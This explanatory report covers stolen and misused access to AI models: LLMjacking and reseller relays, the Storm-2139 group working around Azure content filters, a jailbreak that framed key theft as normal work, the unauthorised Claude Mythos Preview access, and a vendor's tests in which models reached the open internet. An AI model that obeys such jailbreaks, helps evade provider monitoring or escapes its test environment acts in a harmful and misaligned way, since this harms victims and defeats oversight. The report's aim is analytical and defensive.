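A thief with enough cloud access can also avoid hosted models. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects a group allegedly linked to China of running open-weight models inside other organisations' cloud accounts. The models run on the victim's computers, and no model provider can log the requests.

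The limits in the table depend on the software that enforces them. Help Net Security describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in a program that routes requests to AI models and turned ordinary keys into administrator credentials. A thief can therefore sometimes get more access from a credential than it was meant to give.

### Why a vetted account is worth more to some thieves

Whether vetted access makes an account more valuable to a thief depends on what the thief wants. Someone who resells cheap access to programmers mainly needs an account with a large usage allowance and an owner who is slow to notice the charges. A vetted account may be a poor choice for this if the developer monitors it more closely.

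Approval is useful to an attacker, but how useful depends on the tier. In OpenAI's August tests, Daybreak Blue barely reduced refusals of advanced attack requests, so a stolen Blue key would have given an attacker little extra help with them. A stolen Red key would have helped a great deal, because it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, which completed nearly all of those requests.

An attacker who steals a credential also avoids the developer's review. They don't need a plausible company, a history of security work or a face that matches a passport, because the account holder has already supplied these. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, calls a compromised account the most obvious way into OpenAI's programme. The group has an interest in selling passkeys as the remedy, but the reasoning is sound. If vetting works well, honest applicants hold most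 of the approved accounts, and stealing one may be easier than passing the review.

A vetted account is also useful to an attacker because its owner has good reasons to make alarming requests. According to IT Brief New Zealand, approved security users may handle malware samples, test detection systems, validate vulnerabilities and examine patches. A thief who asks whether a flaw is exploitable would be asking a question the owner regularly asks.

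Suppose, with invented figures, that an accounting firm normally sends no requests about exploits, while a firm of penetration testers sends 400 a week. If a thief uses each firm's account to send ten such requests, a provider could easily notice the ten from the accounting firm. The ten from the penetration testers would be a 2.5% increase, well within what a busy week might produce. A rule strict enough to catch the thief there would also repeatedly flag the testers' own work.

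A stolen credential doesn't hide a thief completely. A tester normally works on a client's systems, during working hours, and writes a report at the end. A thief may ask about a hospital the firm has never worked for, or send requests when all its staff are asleep. The firm can spot these differences more easily than the developer because it knows which jobs it has taken on, while a developer that sees only the text of a request would have to ask.

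After an attack, the account's records may also lead investigators to the verified holder, who is another victim. That person may lose access while the developer investigates, and may struggle to prove that somebody else sent the requests.

### The chance that someone loses a credential

A programme with many users gives thieves many people to target, and they need to compromise only one. A simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of users. Let N be the number of people who hold a credential, and p the chance that a thief compromises a given holder within a year. Assume that p is the same for every holder and that compromises are independent.

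A single holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Since the holders are independent, the probability that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one compromise is everything else:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The values of p below are invented for illustration, because no source gives a reliable rate for approved users of frontier models.

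| Holders | Chance of at least one compromise if p = 0.5% | If p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 4,000 | Over 99.99% | 86% |

If each holder has a 0.5% risk of compromise per year, the chance that at least one is compromised within a year passes 50% at 139 holders. A developer that expands from 40 holders to 1,000 and wants to keep the overall chance at 18% has to cut each holder's risk by a factor of 25, to about 0.02%.

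N is the number of credential holders, not member organisations, so a programme with 40 organisations belongs in the second row if 25 employees at each have their own credentials.

The table also understates the benefit of better account protection. With 1,000 holders, cutting p tenfold reduces the chance of at least one compromise in a year only from 99.3% to 39%, but it reduces the expected number of compromises, N × p, from five a year to one every two years. A developer concerned with total damage therefore gets the full tenfold benefit, though a 39% chance of compromise is still uncomfortably high for a developer that fears a single catastrophic misuse.

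### What the formula leaves out

One event can expose many holders, so their risks are not really independent. The collection of stolen data that Okta examined came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Suppliers create a similar risk. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions a breach tied to the analytics company Mixpanel that exposed the names and email addresses of OpenAI customers. Those details would help a criminal send convincing fake login messages to many customers at once, though they are not credentials. The article also mentions that hackers used a compromised third-party AI account to get into internal systems at the technology company Vercel.

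For the same risk per holder, shared causes make compromises less frequent but larger. Suppose all 1,000 holders keep their keys with one supplier, the supplier has a 0.5% chance of a breach each year, and nothing else can go wrong. Each holder's risk is still 0.5%, and the expected number of compromises is still five a year. But the chance of at least one is 0.5%, instead of 99.3% when the risks are independent, and a breach exposes all 1,000 keys at once. Real programmes fall between the two cases. They face a steady risk of single thefts and a smaller risk of a very large one, and the formula describes only the first.

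The formula also treats every account as equally valuable. According to Infor.pl, Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that nobody on criminal forums will pay much for a private person's AI account, but that company accounts do sell. Accounts within a trusted-access programme may differ even more in value. If only 20 of 1,000 holders can use the most dangerous model, and each has the same invented 0.5% risk of being compromised, a thief has about a 10% chance of compromising at least one of them.

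Those 20 probably don't face an average risk, though. They may protect their accounts better than most people, but determined attackers have more reason to target them. Attackers can also sort through credentials they stole in bulk. Of the 44,791 unencrypted tokens in Okta's sample, 17.7% contained readable personal information such as a name, phone number or email address. An attacker could look up the names to find people who work in security, and could still try to deceive them after the tokens expired.

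Finally, the formula counts a ten-minute theft the same as one that lasts three months. If five holders a year lose a credential and each theft goes unnoticed for 30 days, thieves have 150 days of access a year. If the customer or the provider notices each theft within a day, the total falls to at most five days. Quick detection can therefore reduce the damage even when a developer can do little to reduce p.

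How quickly a theft must be caught depends on the thief. GBHackers (2025) reports an experiment in which Entro Labs deliberately published working cloud keys and found that strangers began probing them after 17 minutes on average. The experiment comes from a security vendor and covers only keys left in public, so it doesn't show how fast thieves use credentials they take privately. In one case Google investigated, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. A spending alert could stop that kind of theft early, but it would do little against someone who needs only 20 answers from a restricted model, since 20 requests cost almost nothing and take less than an hour.

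## The trade in stolen access to AI models

Most of the stolen access to AI models that investigators have documented is ordinary paid access. Thieves use it themselves or sell it, and the account's owner gets the bill. Investigators have followed this trade through the logs of hijacked cloud accounts, a lawsuit, decoy servers, criminal forums and break-ins they investigated for companies. They have learned a lot about prices and bills, but much less about what buyers do with the models.

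### The first reports, in 2024

Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described intruders who took cloud credentials from a computer running web software with a known flaw. Their script could test credentials on ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It ran no real queries, but checked what each credential could do, how heavily a thief could use it and, where possible, whether the account kept a record of prompts.

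Sysdig could follow the intruders through the cloud account's logs. It also found signs of a relay, a program that lets many people send requests through a pool of stolen accounts without seeing the credentials. Sysdig concluded that the intruders meant to sell access, though it did not describe a sale.

The figure that made the case famous, over $46,000 a day in charges, is a calculation rather than a bill. Brucato assumed that a thief used Claude 2 as heavily as Amazon then allowed, in four regions at once. The limit was 500,000 tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text), and the average price was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

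500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

A thief who did this would also use up the account's quota, so the owner could no longer use the model.

Later that year Sysdig raised its estimate of what a theft could cost the victim to more than $100,000 a day if the thief used Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. It also saw a tenfold increase in requests to models in July 2024. CyberInsider reports that thieves sent over 85,000 requests on July 11 alone. It lists personal use and getting around bans and sanctions among their motives. The request counts cover only activity Sysdig could see, so they are better evidence of growth than of the size of the trade.

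### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. According to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), Microsoft sued on December 19, 2024, and a federal judge in Virginia authorised it to seize a website the company considered central to the scheme.

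Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

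Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and produced thousands of harmful images. Their software gave users a simple form, so people who couldn't program could use a stolen key. Some of the defendants' relays also worked with other companies' AI services. Of the seven users Microsoft had identified by then, four had made abusive images of celebrities. The other three did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so some of the group's users may simply have wanted free access.

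Microsoft gave two accounts of how the group got the keys. In its public announcement, it said that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources. In its complaint, filed the same day, it said that the precise method was unknown but that there appeared to be a pattern of systematic theft. The complaint is more cautious and probably more reliable. Both accounts are one side's allegations in a civil case, though Microsoft could check much of what it alleged against its own service records.

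The lawsuit caused quarrels within the group. Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed one another, and a tip that one relay had over 3,500 users. That figure comes from an anonymous accuser and may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, a few stolen keys were serving many people.

### What decoy servers attract

Researchers also study thieves by setting up decoys, which are computers that look vulnerable and record what visitors try to do. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by their company, Pillar Security. They give a daily average of 972, but those totals work out to 875.

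Pillar's decoys imitated AI servers left open to the internet without a login. Some visitors tried placeholder keys, which programmers use for testing, but Cohen and Fogel do not describe visitors using stolen keys. Their count therefore measures how often people look for unprotected servers, and much of the activity it includes is unrelated to reselling access to models. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign targeting servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases.

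Pillar linked some of the visits to a commercial reseller. Computers associated with the reseller tested open servers an average of two to eight hours after someone had scanned the internet for such servers. The reseller offered discounted access to more than 30 AI providers, advertised on chat services, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Pillar attributed the operation to one person, identified only by an online alias. Morin (2026) wrote in Sysdig's *LLMjacking* that such markets remove the need for technical skill, because people can buy access that someone else has hijacked.

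Symantec, another security company, ran a decoy in the summer of 2026 and recorded over 127,000 requests. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), these included attempts to use stolen API keys, as well as searches for models and exposed settings files. One visitor mistook the decoy for a working model and instructed it to find new targets, break into them, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

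Unprotected servers often run open-weight models, which a thief could download anyway, so the thief gains only computing power. Other servers are gateways to a company's paid accounts with AI providers, and a thief who finds one can use those accounts much as if they had found an API key.

### The Google and Mandiant report of November 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 with Google's subsidiary Mandiant. Companies hire Mandiant after a break-in, so its investigators can examine the victim's accounts and bills. Google's analysts also watch the places where criminals advertise. The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

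Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Mandiant as saying it responded to "multiple incidents" in 2026, but this doesn't show how common such thefts are. Companies that hire Mandiant have probably also lost more than most victims.

Google found that one set of criminals breaks into companies and another sells the access. The sellers run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen credentials, measure how much each customer uses and hide where the requests come from. In one investigation, Google saw two groups cooperate in this way. Working together spares the intruder from having to find customers and the mixer's operator from having to know how to break in. It also makes the business harder to stop, because when a victim revokes a key, the mixer can move its customers to another victim's key.

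One mixer sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, according to Help Net Security, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence, because other resellers charge even less by exploiting free credits or sharing subscriptions. But Google also identified someone who supplied the service with stolen keys. The service also announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

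In the incident Google investigated, that supplier made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The service would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to pay such a bill itself. The thief may have used the keys for longer than those eight hours, so it is unclear whether the whole bill built up in that time. If it did, the average request cost almost $2, and the victim lost far more in a day than the "$100,000 in a single day" that Google gives for its worst incidents.

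In another case, an intruder registered an internet address that resembled the address of one of a company's internal computers and used it to pass the company's AI access to a different resale service. The service's customers used up the company's quotas. A theft like this can interrupt a victim's business even if the provider later cancels the charges.

### Switching on services the victim never used

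Mandiant found that an intruder can run up a bill at a company that has never used AI. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, adds that one intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

Mandiant investigated a similar case for an earlier Google report, published on September 8. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes how an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a token for a code-storage site that a developer had exposed by accident. The intruder switched on Google's AI service for businesses, created an account to keep access, and searched the company's databases for more keys. They then asked for a larger quota of the processors that run AI models and started several large machines. They also ran an AI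 system on the company's data, at the company's expense, which could help them study what they had stolen.

The problem grew quickly in 2026. Jamie Collier of Google told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year but now saw a whole ecosystem, according to Infor.pl. One explanation, which his colleague John Hultquist gives in LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, is that companies are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use, so an intruder is more likely to go unnoticed now. A company that doesn't know how much it normally spends on AI can't easily spot extra charges from stolen access.

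### What the bills amount to

News articles often put calculated costs beside real charges, which makes the trade's price seem unchanged since 2024. Kirk (2026) gives a smaller example in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for Okta. In April 2026 a software architect found $25,000 of unauthorised charges on his bill from an AI provider.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
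|---|---|---|
| $46,080 a day | Calculated cost of using Claude 2 up to its limits | Brucato |
| Over $100,000 a day | Potential cost with Claude 3 Opus in 2024 | Sysdig |
| $25,000 | One customer's unauthorised charges in April 2026 | Kirk |
| Over $100,000 in one day | Charges in individual incidents in 2026 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Up to $1 million | Total charges at some organisations before they cut off the thief | Infosecurity Magazine |

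Kirk also mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. It could be the victim in Google's report, so the two reports should not be counted as separate thefts. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, which is well beyond any documented case. Even if the bill of nearly $1 million built up within eight hours, it would have averaged only about $12,500 every six minutes.

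All these figures are in the provider's prices, so they measure the harm to victims but overstate the criminals' income. The mixer sells the access for a fraction of those prices, so a thief who runs up $1 million in charges earns less than $1 million.

### Prices on criminal markets

According to LB.ua, Google's researchers have found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, so they evidently expect to lose accounts regularly and price in the loss.

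Yet SecurityBrief US reports that average prices for AI accounts on these markets more than doubled in 2026. This is compatible with discounts of up to 97%, since the average can rise while some accounts stay cheap. ITmedia reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers both increased sharply, which suggests that demand grew faster than supply. Alternatively, sellers may have moved towards more valuable accounts. Collier has said that company accounts sell and private ones are worth little, so a larger share of company accounts would raise the average even if neither type became more expensive.

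Demand centres on Claude, Gemini and AI tools for programmers. ITmedia explains that advanced models have become expensive for criminals who want to use them at scale. This is plausible for someone running an automated attack for 100,000 steps, but less so for someone who needs occasional help with a phishing email. Stolen access also hides the user's identity.

### Where the credentials leak

Many credentials leak without a break-in, for example when a programmer writes an API key into a program and then publishes the code. Help Net Security reports that one group collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Criminals can have a key for some time before the victim receives the first large bill.

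Other stolen credentials come from infected computers. Malicious software has long collected saved passwords and session tokens from browsers. Some of it now also looks for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in readable form, according to SecurityBrief US. A strong password and a second login step on the owner's account do not protect a key stored in a file.

Criminals who infect enough computers can compile very large lists of logins without breaking into an AI company. Even if a seller had 20 million ChatGPT credentials, as alleged, the number alone would not show that OpenAI had suffered a breach. A seller can also pad a list with old passwords, duplicates and closed accounts. It would be more informative to know how many of the credentials still worked and how many belonged to companies.

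In Mandiant's cases, intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Once inside, they searched code and databases for more credentials, as in the September case, where one exposed token led to a company's whole AI service. A company that carefully protects its AI keys can still lose them if someone exposes a key to another part of its systems.

Criminals can also steal credentials by tampering with software that many companies install. In late March 2026, a criminal group claimed responsibility for compromising several software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to send requests to several AI providers through one program. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the group added code that copied cloud keys and code-storage tokens from the computers that companies use to build software. It then made money from these credentials by working with ransomware and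 extortion gangs.

LiteLLM is an attractive target because a company may give it keys for all its AI providers. Google warned that the compromise could expose many of these keys, but did not report how many were stolen or used. The known profits came from extortion, not from reselling access to models. This incident is separate from the one in Google's November report, in which an intruder exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to gain administrator rights.

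### What the buyer receives

A buyer cannot be sure of getting the advertised model. Every request passes through the reseller's relay, which could send it to a cheaper model and return the answer under the expensive model's name. The buyer might never notice the substitution if the question is easy.

Relays change what customers see. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139's system could replace the original data attached to an image with its own. TechRadar quotes Google's account of an intruder who offered several frontier models under an invented brand name. Both cases show that the relay operator controls the label on an answer, though neither proves that a reseller delivered the wrong model. Help Net Security is right to say that the $60 service offered "supposed access" to the most advanced models.

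A seller with plenty of stolen keys has little reason to substitute a cheaper model, because the keys' owners pay for the expensive one. A seller who has just lost its best key is tempted to quietly send requests to an open-weight model rather than annoy customers by announcing an outage. A researcher could test for this by sending the same difficult questions many times to both the reseller and the provider's official service and comparing the answers. The repetition is needed because models often answer the same question differently.

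An advertisement for stolen access to a model is poor evidence that criminals can use it. An offer to sell access to Claude Mythos 5, for example, would show only that people wanted it.

### Paid computing and vetted access

Someone who steals vetted access gets something the developer would have refused to sell them, unlike paid computing, which they could have bought. None of the cases above is a documented theft of vetted access to a restricted frontier model, such as GPT-6 Cyber or Claude Mythos 5. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to sharing than to theft.

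The Storm-2139 case comes closest to the theft of a Daybreak Red key. Microsoft described the Azure OpenAI Service as a "Limited Access" product for which customers had to meet eligibility criteria, so the group used stolen keys to reach a service that screened its customers. Microsoft also gave a smaller set of approved customers full control of the content filters and let some customers turn off abuse monitoring. A key stolen from one of these customers would have been much more like a stolen Daybreak Red key.

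In its account of the facts, Microsoft does not allege that the group had such a key, and the design of the software suggests that it did not depend on one. The software was meant to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts, and it showed users when the filters had rejected a request, which helped them learn what would get through. These features would have been much less useful to someone who could switch off the filters. The group apparently stole ordinary access and then worked around the safeguards.

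The visitor to Symantec's decoy had a similar plan. According to Markovic, the instructions included a jailbreak, part of which described collecting secret keys as normal programming work that the model should never refuse. The attackers expected the hijacked model to have its usual safeguards and tried to bypass them with the jailbreak.

Resellers' advertisements also suggest that the trade is in ordinary access. Okta's researchers found more than half a dozen services selling illegal access to AI models. According to The Hacker News, the one they examined most closely offered three versions of Claude Opus and one of Claude Sonnet in August 2026, all of which Anthropic sells to the public.

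In 2024 cloud customers needed approval before using some models, but the process was usually quick. Brucato reports that cloud companies approved some requests automatically and asked customers to fill in a short form for others, which he calls a "speed bump" for attackers. An intruder who controls a company's account can fill in the form on its behalf. GPT-6 Cyber should be harder to obtain this way. An intruder would have to get through OpenAI's own review without anyone at the victim company noticing, so it would be easier to find a company that already had approval.

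The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen vetted access, because the methods described above would probably miss it. A few dozen requests to a restricted model would not stand out on a victim's bill. A decoy that imitates an unprotected server will not attract someone who wants a particular firm's Daybreak credential. Analysts who watch criminal markets will not see a credential that a thief keeps instead of selling. The prompts might reveal the theft, but some victims have no record of them. Brucato found that one relay's developers said it would not use Amazon keys from accounts that kept such records.

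Restricted models are also new and have few users, so reports of such thefts should become more likely as developers admit more customers. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how many approved accounts they have suspended over suspected credential theft and how long each thief had access.

Stolen access to public models can still help attackers. Hultquist warns in Sugue's article of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". A criminal who does not pay for these models can attack more targets, while defenders pay full price for the same tools. Vetting does not prevent this, because the thief does not need a restricted model. Preventing it requires better protection of ordinary keys, including those at companies that have never considered themselves AI users.

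## The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

The best-known case of outsiders using a restricted frontier model became public on April 21, 2026, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a few members of a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. One of them reportedly already had permission to use Anthropic's models for work, so they didn't need to steal a login.

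### From the announcement to Bloomberg's report

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, its access programme for selected defenders, on April 7. It justified restricting access with its own test results. In one test, which Willison quotes, models tried to turn Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

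The model's existence was public by then. Fortune had already reported on it after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* has the longest extract from Bloomberg's report. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord and looked for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that searched public websites. It reportedly reached Mythos Preview by using a contractor's existing access and guessing the model's online location from details in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Members used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and avoided questions about security so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The group also claimed to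 have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who feared reprisal, and on documentation it viewed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. In the Slashdot extract, Bloomberg's source appears to be the contractor. If so, the source knew firsthand how the group got in, but also had a strong interest in presenting the access as harmless.

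### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a system that an outside firm uses for its work with Anthropic. CBS News received a similar statement by email on April 22, which it reported in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had so far found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

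| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic had found no effect on its own systems | Anthropic, as of April 22 |
| The group had used the model regularly since April 7 | Bloomberg's source, who also supplied supporting material |
| The group combined a contractor's access with details from Mercor | Bloomberg's source |
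| The group sent no security requests | Bloomberg's source |
| The group could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source |

A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model when it spoke to Bloomberg. It is much weaker evidence of when the access began, and no evidence of what members did outside the demonstration.

A note dated April 29 in devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026) states that Anthropic had publicly confirmed the unauthorised access. It cites CBS News and TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, but both report only an investigation. CBS News wrote that Anthropic "confirmed its investigation into the possible Mythos breach", which could be misread as confirmation of the breach. The blog post *Claude Mythos* states that Anthropic never confirmed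 a breach. On May 27, Harris's *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (2026) still separated what was known from what had yet to be verified.

In its April statements, Anthropic did not say how many people used the model or when they lost access. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Bloomberg reported that the group still had access. Anthropic also had a reason to choose its words carefully because, as The Next Web points out, it was suing the US Department of Defense at the time for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about how safely anyone can control Anthropic's AI.

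### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models, so it holds their personal details and data from the developers it works for. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into the company and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The intruders got in through LiteLLM, the software for routing AI requests that a different group had tampered with in late March. People whose information leaked have brought several class actions, and Meta has paused its contracts with Mercor.

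Tom's Hardware concludes that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic, and traces the cause further back to alleged "fake security credentials" that LiteLLM got from a supplier called Delve. The phrase probably refers to certificates of good security practice rather than logins, and a false certificate might hide weak security but wouldn't give anyone access.

The link from Mercor to Anthropic is also looser than this suggests. The group reportedly learned from the leaked details how Anthropic names the online locations of its models, which helped it guess where the new one was. But an address isn't a credential, and without the contractor's access the group should have received an error message. Bloomberg also doesn't say that the contractor worked for Mercor. It named Mercor but withheld the name of the company that had provided the contractor's access, so the two companies are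 probably different.

A less predictable name would only have made Anthropic's new model harder to find. Kyars (2026) argues on a personal blog that a developer should protect a system by "making sure the wrong badge cannot open the door", even if a visitor knows where the door is.

### Theft, misuse or too much permission

The reports differ on the contractor's role. The Decoder writes that the group used the contractor's "access credentials", while Tom's Hardware writes that the contractor gave colleagues access to the model. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a security professional who attributes the access to "just changing a model name". According to the Bloomberg extract on Slashdot, the contractor had permission to use Anthropic's models and its software for evaluating them.

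In all of these accounts, the case is probably not credential theft, because the contractor belonged to the group and apparently took part willingly. Lapsus$ did steal data from Mercor, but reportedly only the information about names helped the group. It would be theft if another member had secretly copied the contractor's login, but nothing in these accounts suggests that.

"Insider misuse" fits the contractor better, since the contractor had legitimate access and used it for a purpose nobody had approved. If other members used the model through the contractor's account, the contractor was also sharing access. These descriptions account for the contractor's behaviour, but they don't explain why the account gave access to Mythos Preview.

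Whether the contractor's account should have had access to Mythos Preview depends on what the contractor's work required. If the contractor was evaluating older Claude models, the account should have covered only those models, and a request for Mythos Preview should have failed at authorisation even if the group had guessed the model's location correctly. In that case, Anthropic, the vendor or both had given the account too much permission.

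But a firm that evaluates models may need access to them before release. If this vendor was testing Mythos Preview, its access was legitimate, and the mistake was to extend that access to someone who didn't need it, or to leave it in place after that person's work had finished. Bloomberg reported that the person had "performed contract work", which could mean the work had finished, though The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed.

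The Next Web calls the incident "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure". The governance failure is easier for a developer to fix, because Anthropic can't watch how every vendor manages its staff, but it can decide which models each vendor's accounts may open. If the vendor had no need for Mythos Preview, strictly limiting what its accounts could open would have protected the model even with a careless vendor.

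### Identity checks and hardware keys

An identity check on the contractor would almost certainly have made no difference because, as far as the reports show, the contractor was a real person with a real job. A deeper background check might have found the Discord group, but an interest in new AI models is not much of a warning sign in someone whose job is to evaluate them.

The other members never had to pass a check because they relied on the contractor's access. Fear of exposure didn't prevent the misuse either. If the contractor was Bloomberg's source, someone who worried about reprisal and whose name a vendor had on file still went ahead, then talked to a reporter.

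A hardware key, a physical device that a user must have at login, would not have stopped the contractor, who would have had one. It might have stopped the others if they were logging in from other cities with the contractor's password, because they would have needed the device too. It would have made no difference if the contractor logged in and ran their requests for them.

### What Anthropic could have noticed

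The content of the requests would have given Anthropic little evidence that the users were unauthorised. Building a simple website is an ordinary way to try out a new model, and an evaluator might do it several times a day. A filter for detecting cyberattacks would rightly have let these requests through, which is reportedly why the group chose them.

The combination of account and model was more revealing. On April 7 Anthropic knew which organisations it had admitted to Project Glasswing and which vendors were helping it to test the model. A request for Mythos Preview from any other account was suspicious whatever its content, and Anthropic could have found it by comparing the accounts requesting the model with those approved to use it. If the vendor was approved, Anthropic would have needed the vendor to tell it which workers had a reason to use the model.

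Anthropic has not said whether it noticed the access before Bloomberg contacted it. Its statement that it was investigating "a report" is weak evidence that it learned of the access from outside, because companies often say no more than this during an investigation.

IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) stresses that the group used common techniques, and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors. Testing what a vendor's account can open would have been more useful than a questionnaire about passwords and staff training, which would probably have missed this weakness.

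### Little harm, or a lucky escape

The available evidence suggests that the group did little harm. Its members were hobbyists who wanted to try new models, and Bloomberg's source said they had not sent any security requests. The source had reason to play down what they did, but people planning a cyberattack would have been foolish to show a journalist their access. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the access but may still have discouraged its most dangerous use, because the group apparently expected the company to look for security requests and so avoided them.

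The same facts support a more worrying reading. The public knows about this group because somebody in it talked, and criminals with the same access would have kept quiet. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* argues that there is no guarantee that other groups hadn't already used the model unnoticed. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asks readers to imagine the fallout if the next people to gain access were criminals.

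Such a group could have done a lot in two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had complete, working exploits by morning. This is the company's own account of its product, and the engineers weren't trying to hide what they were doing. Even so, an attacker with access from April 7 would have had the model as early as the defenders, who were supposed to get a head start.

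David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access at the 40 or so approved companies, and each new member made a leak more likely. His reasoning is sound, but the contractor in the reported leak worked for a vendor that helped Anthropic evaluate its models, not for a company that had joined Project Glasswing to find flaws in its own software. A risk estimate based only on the list of members would have left this person out, so estimates should also include a developer's suppliers and their temporary workers.

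Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, "it’s already been breached by China". He offered no evidence beyond this comparison, which is weaker than it sounds because the group succeeded by happening to include someone with permission. An intelligence service could try to recruit such a person, and would probably be better at it than a chat group, but that shows only that Chinese access was possible.

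Germaine Tan Shu Ting, a security executive at Darktrace, another security company, told Cyber Daily that the case "shows that the frontline remains identity", and that organisations should assume the threat is already inside. Her second point fits the case better, because Anthropic's main problem was that a contractor it knew could access too much.

### Other weaknesses at vendors

Later in 2026 Anthropic had a different problem with a vendor. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for security tests in which a model had reached the open internet. It found four, all built by the same outside partner. A model got out in these tests because of the vendor's mistake, whereas the April incident involved people getting in through a vendor's access. The search also shows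 that Anthropic can examine a very large number of past records. Finding every account that had used Mythos Preview should have been much simpler, if the records covered the vendor's environment.

In October 2026 researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to reach some sales, personnel and IT data in Anthropic's own systems, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary that relies on a single source. Anthropic reportedly said that its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers did not reach customers' conversations or model weights.

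## How developers protect accounts and limit what a thief can do

OpenAI now requires individuals who want fewer refusals on security work to protect their accounts with a physical security key. A criminal who lures one of them to a fake login page can't capture what is needed to log in to the account. But the security key doesn't protect an API key saved in a file or a session token that a thief has already copied. Developers therefore also limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential and try to detect the theft quickly.

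### How a passkey works

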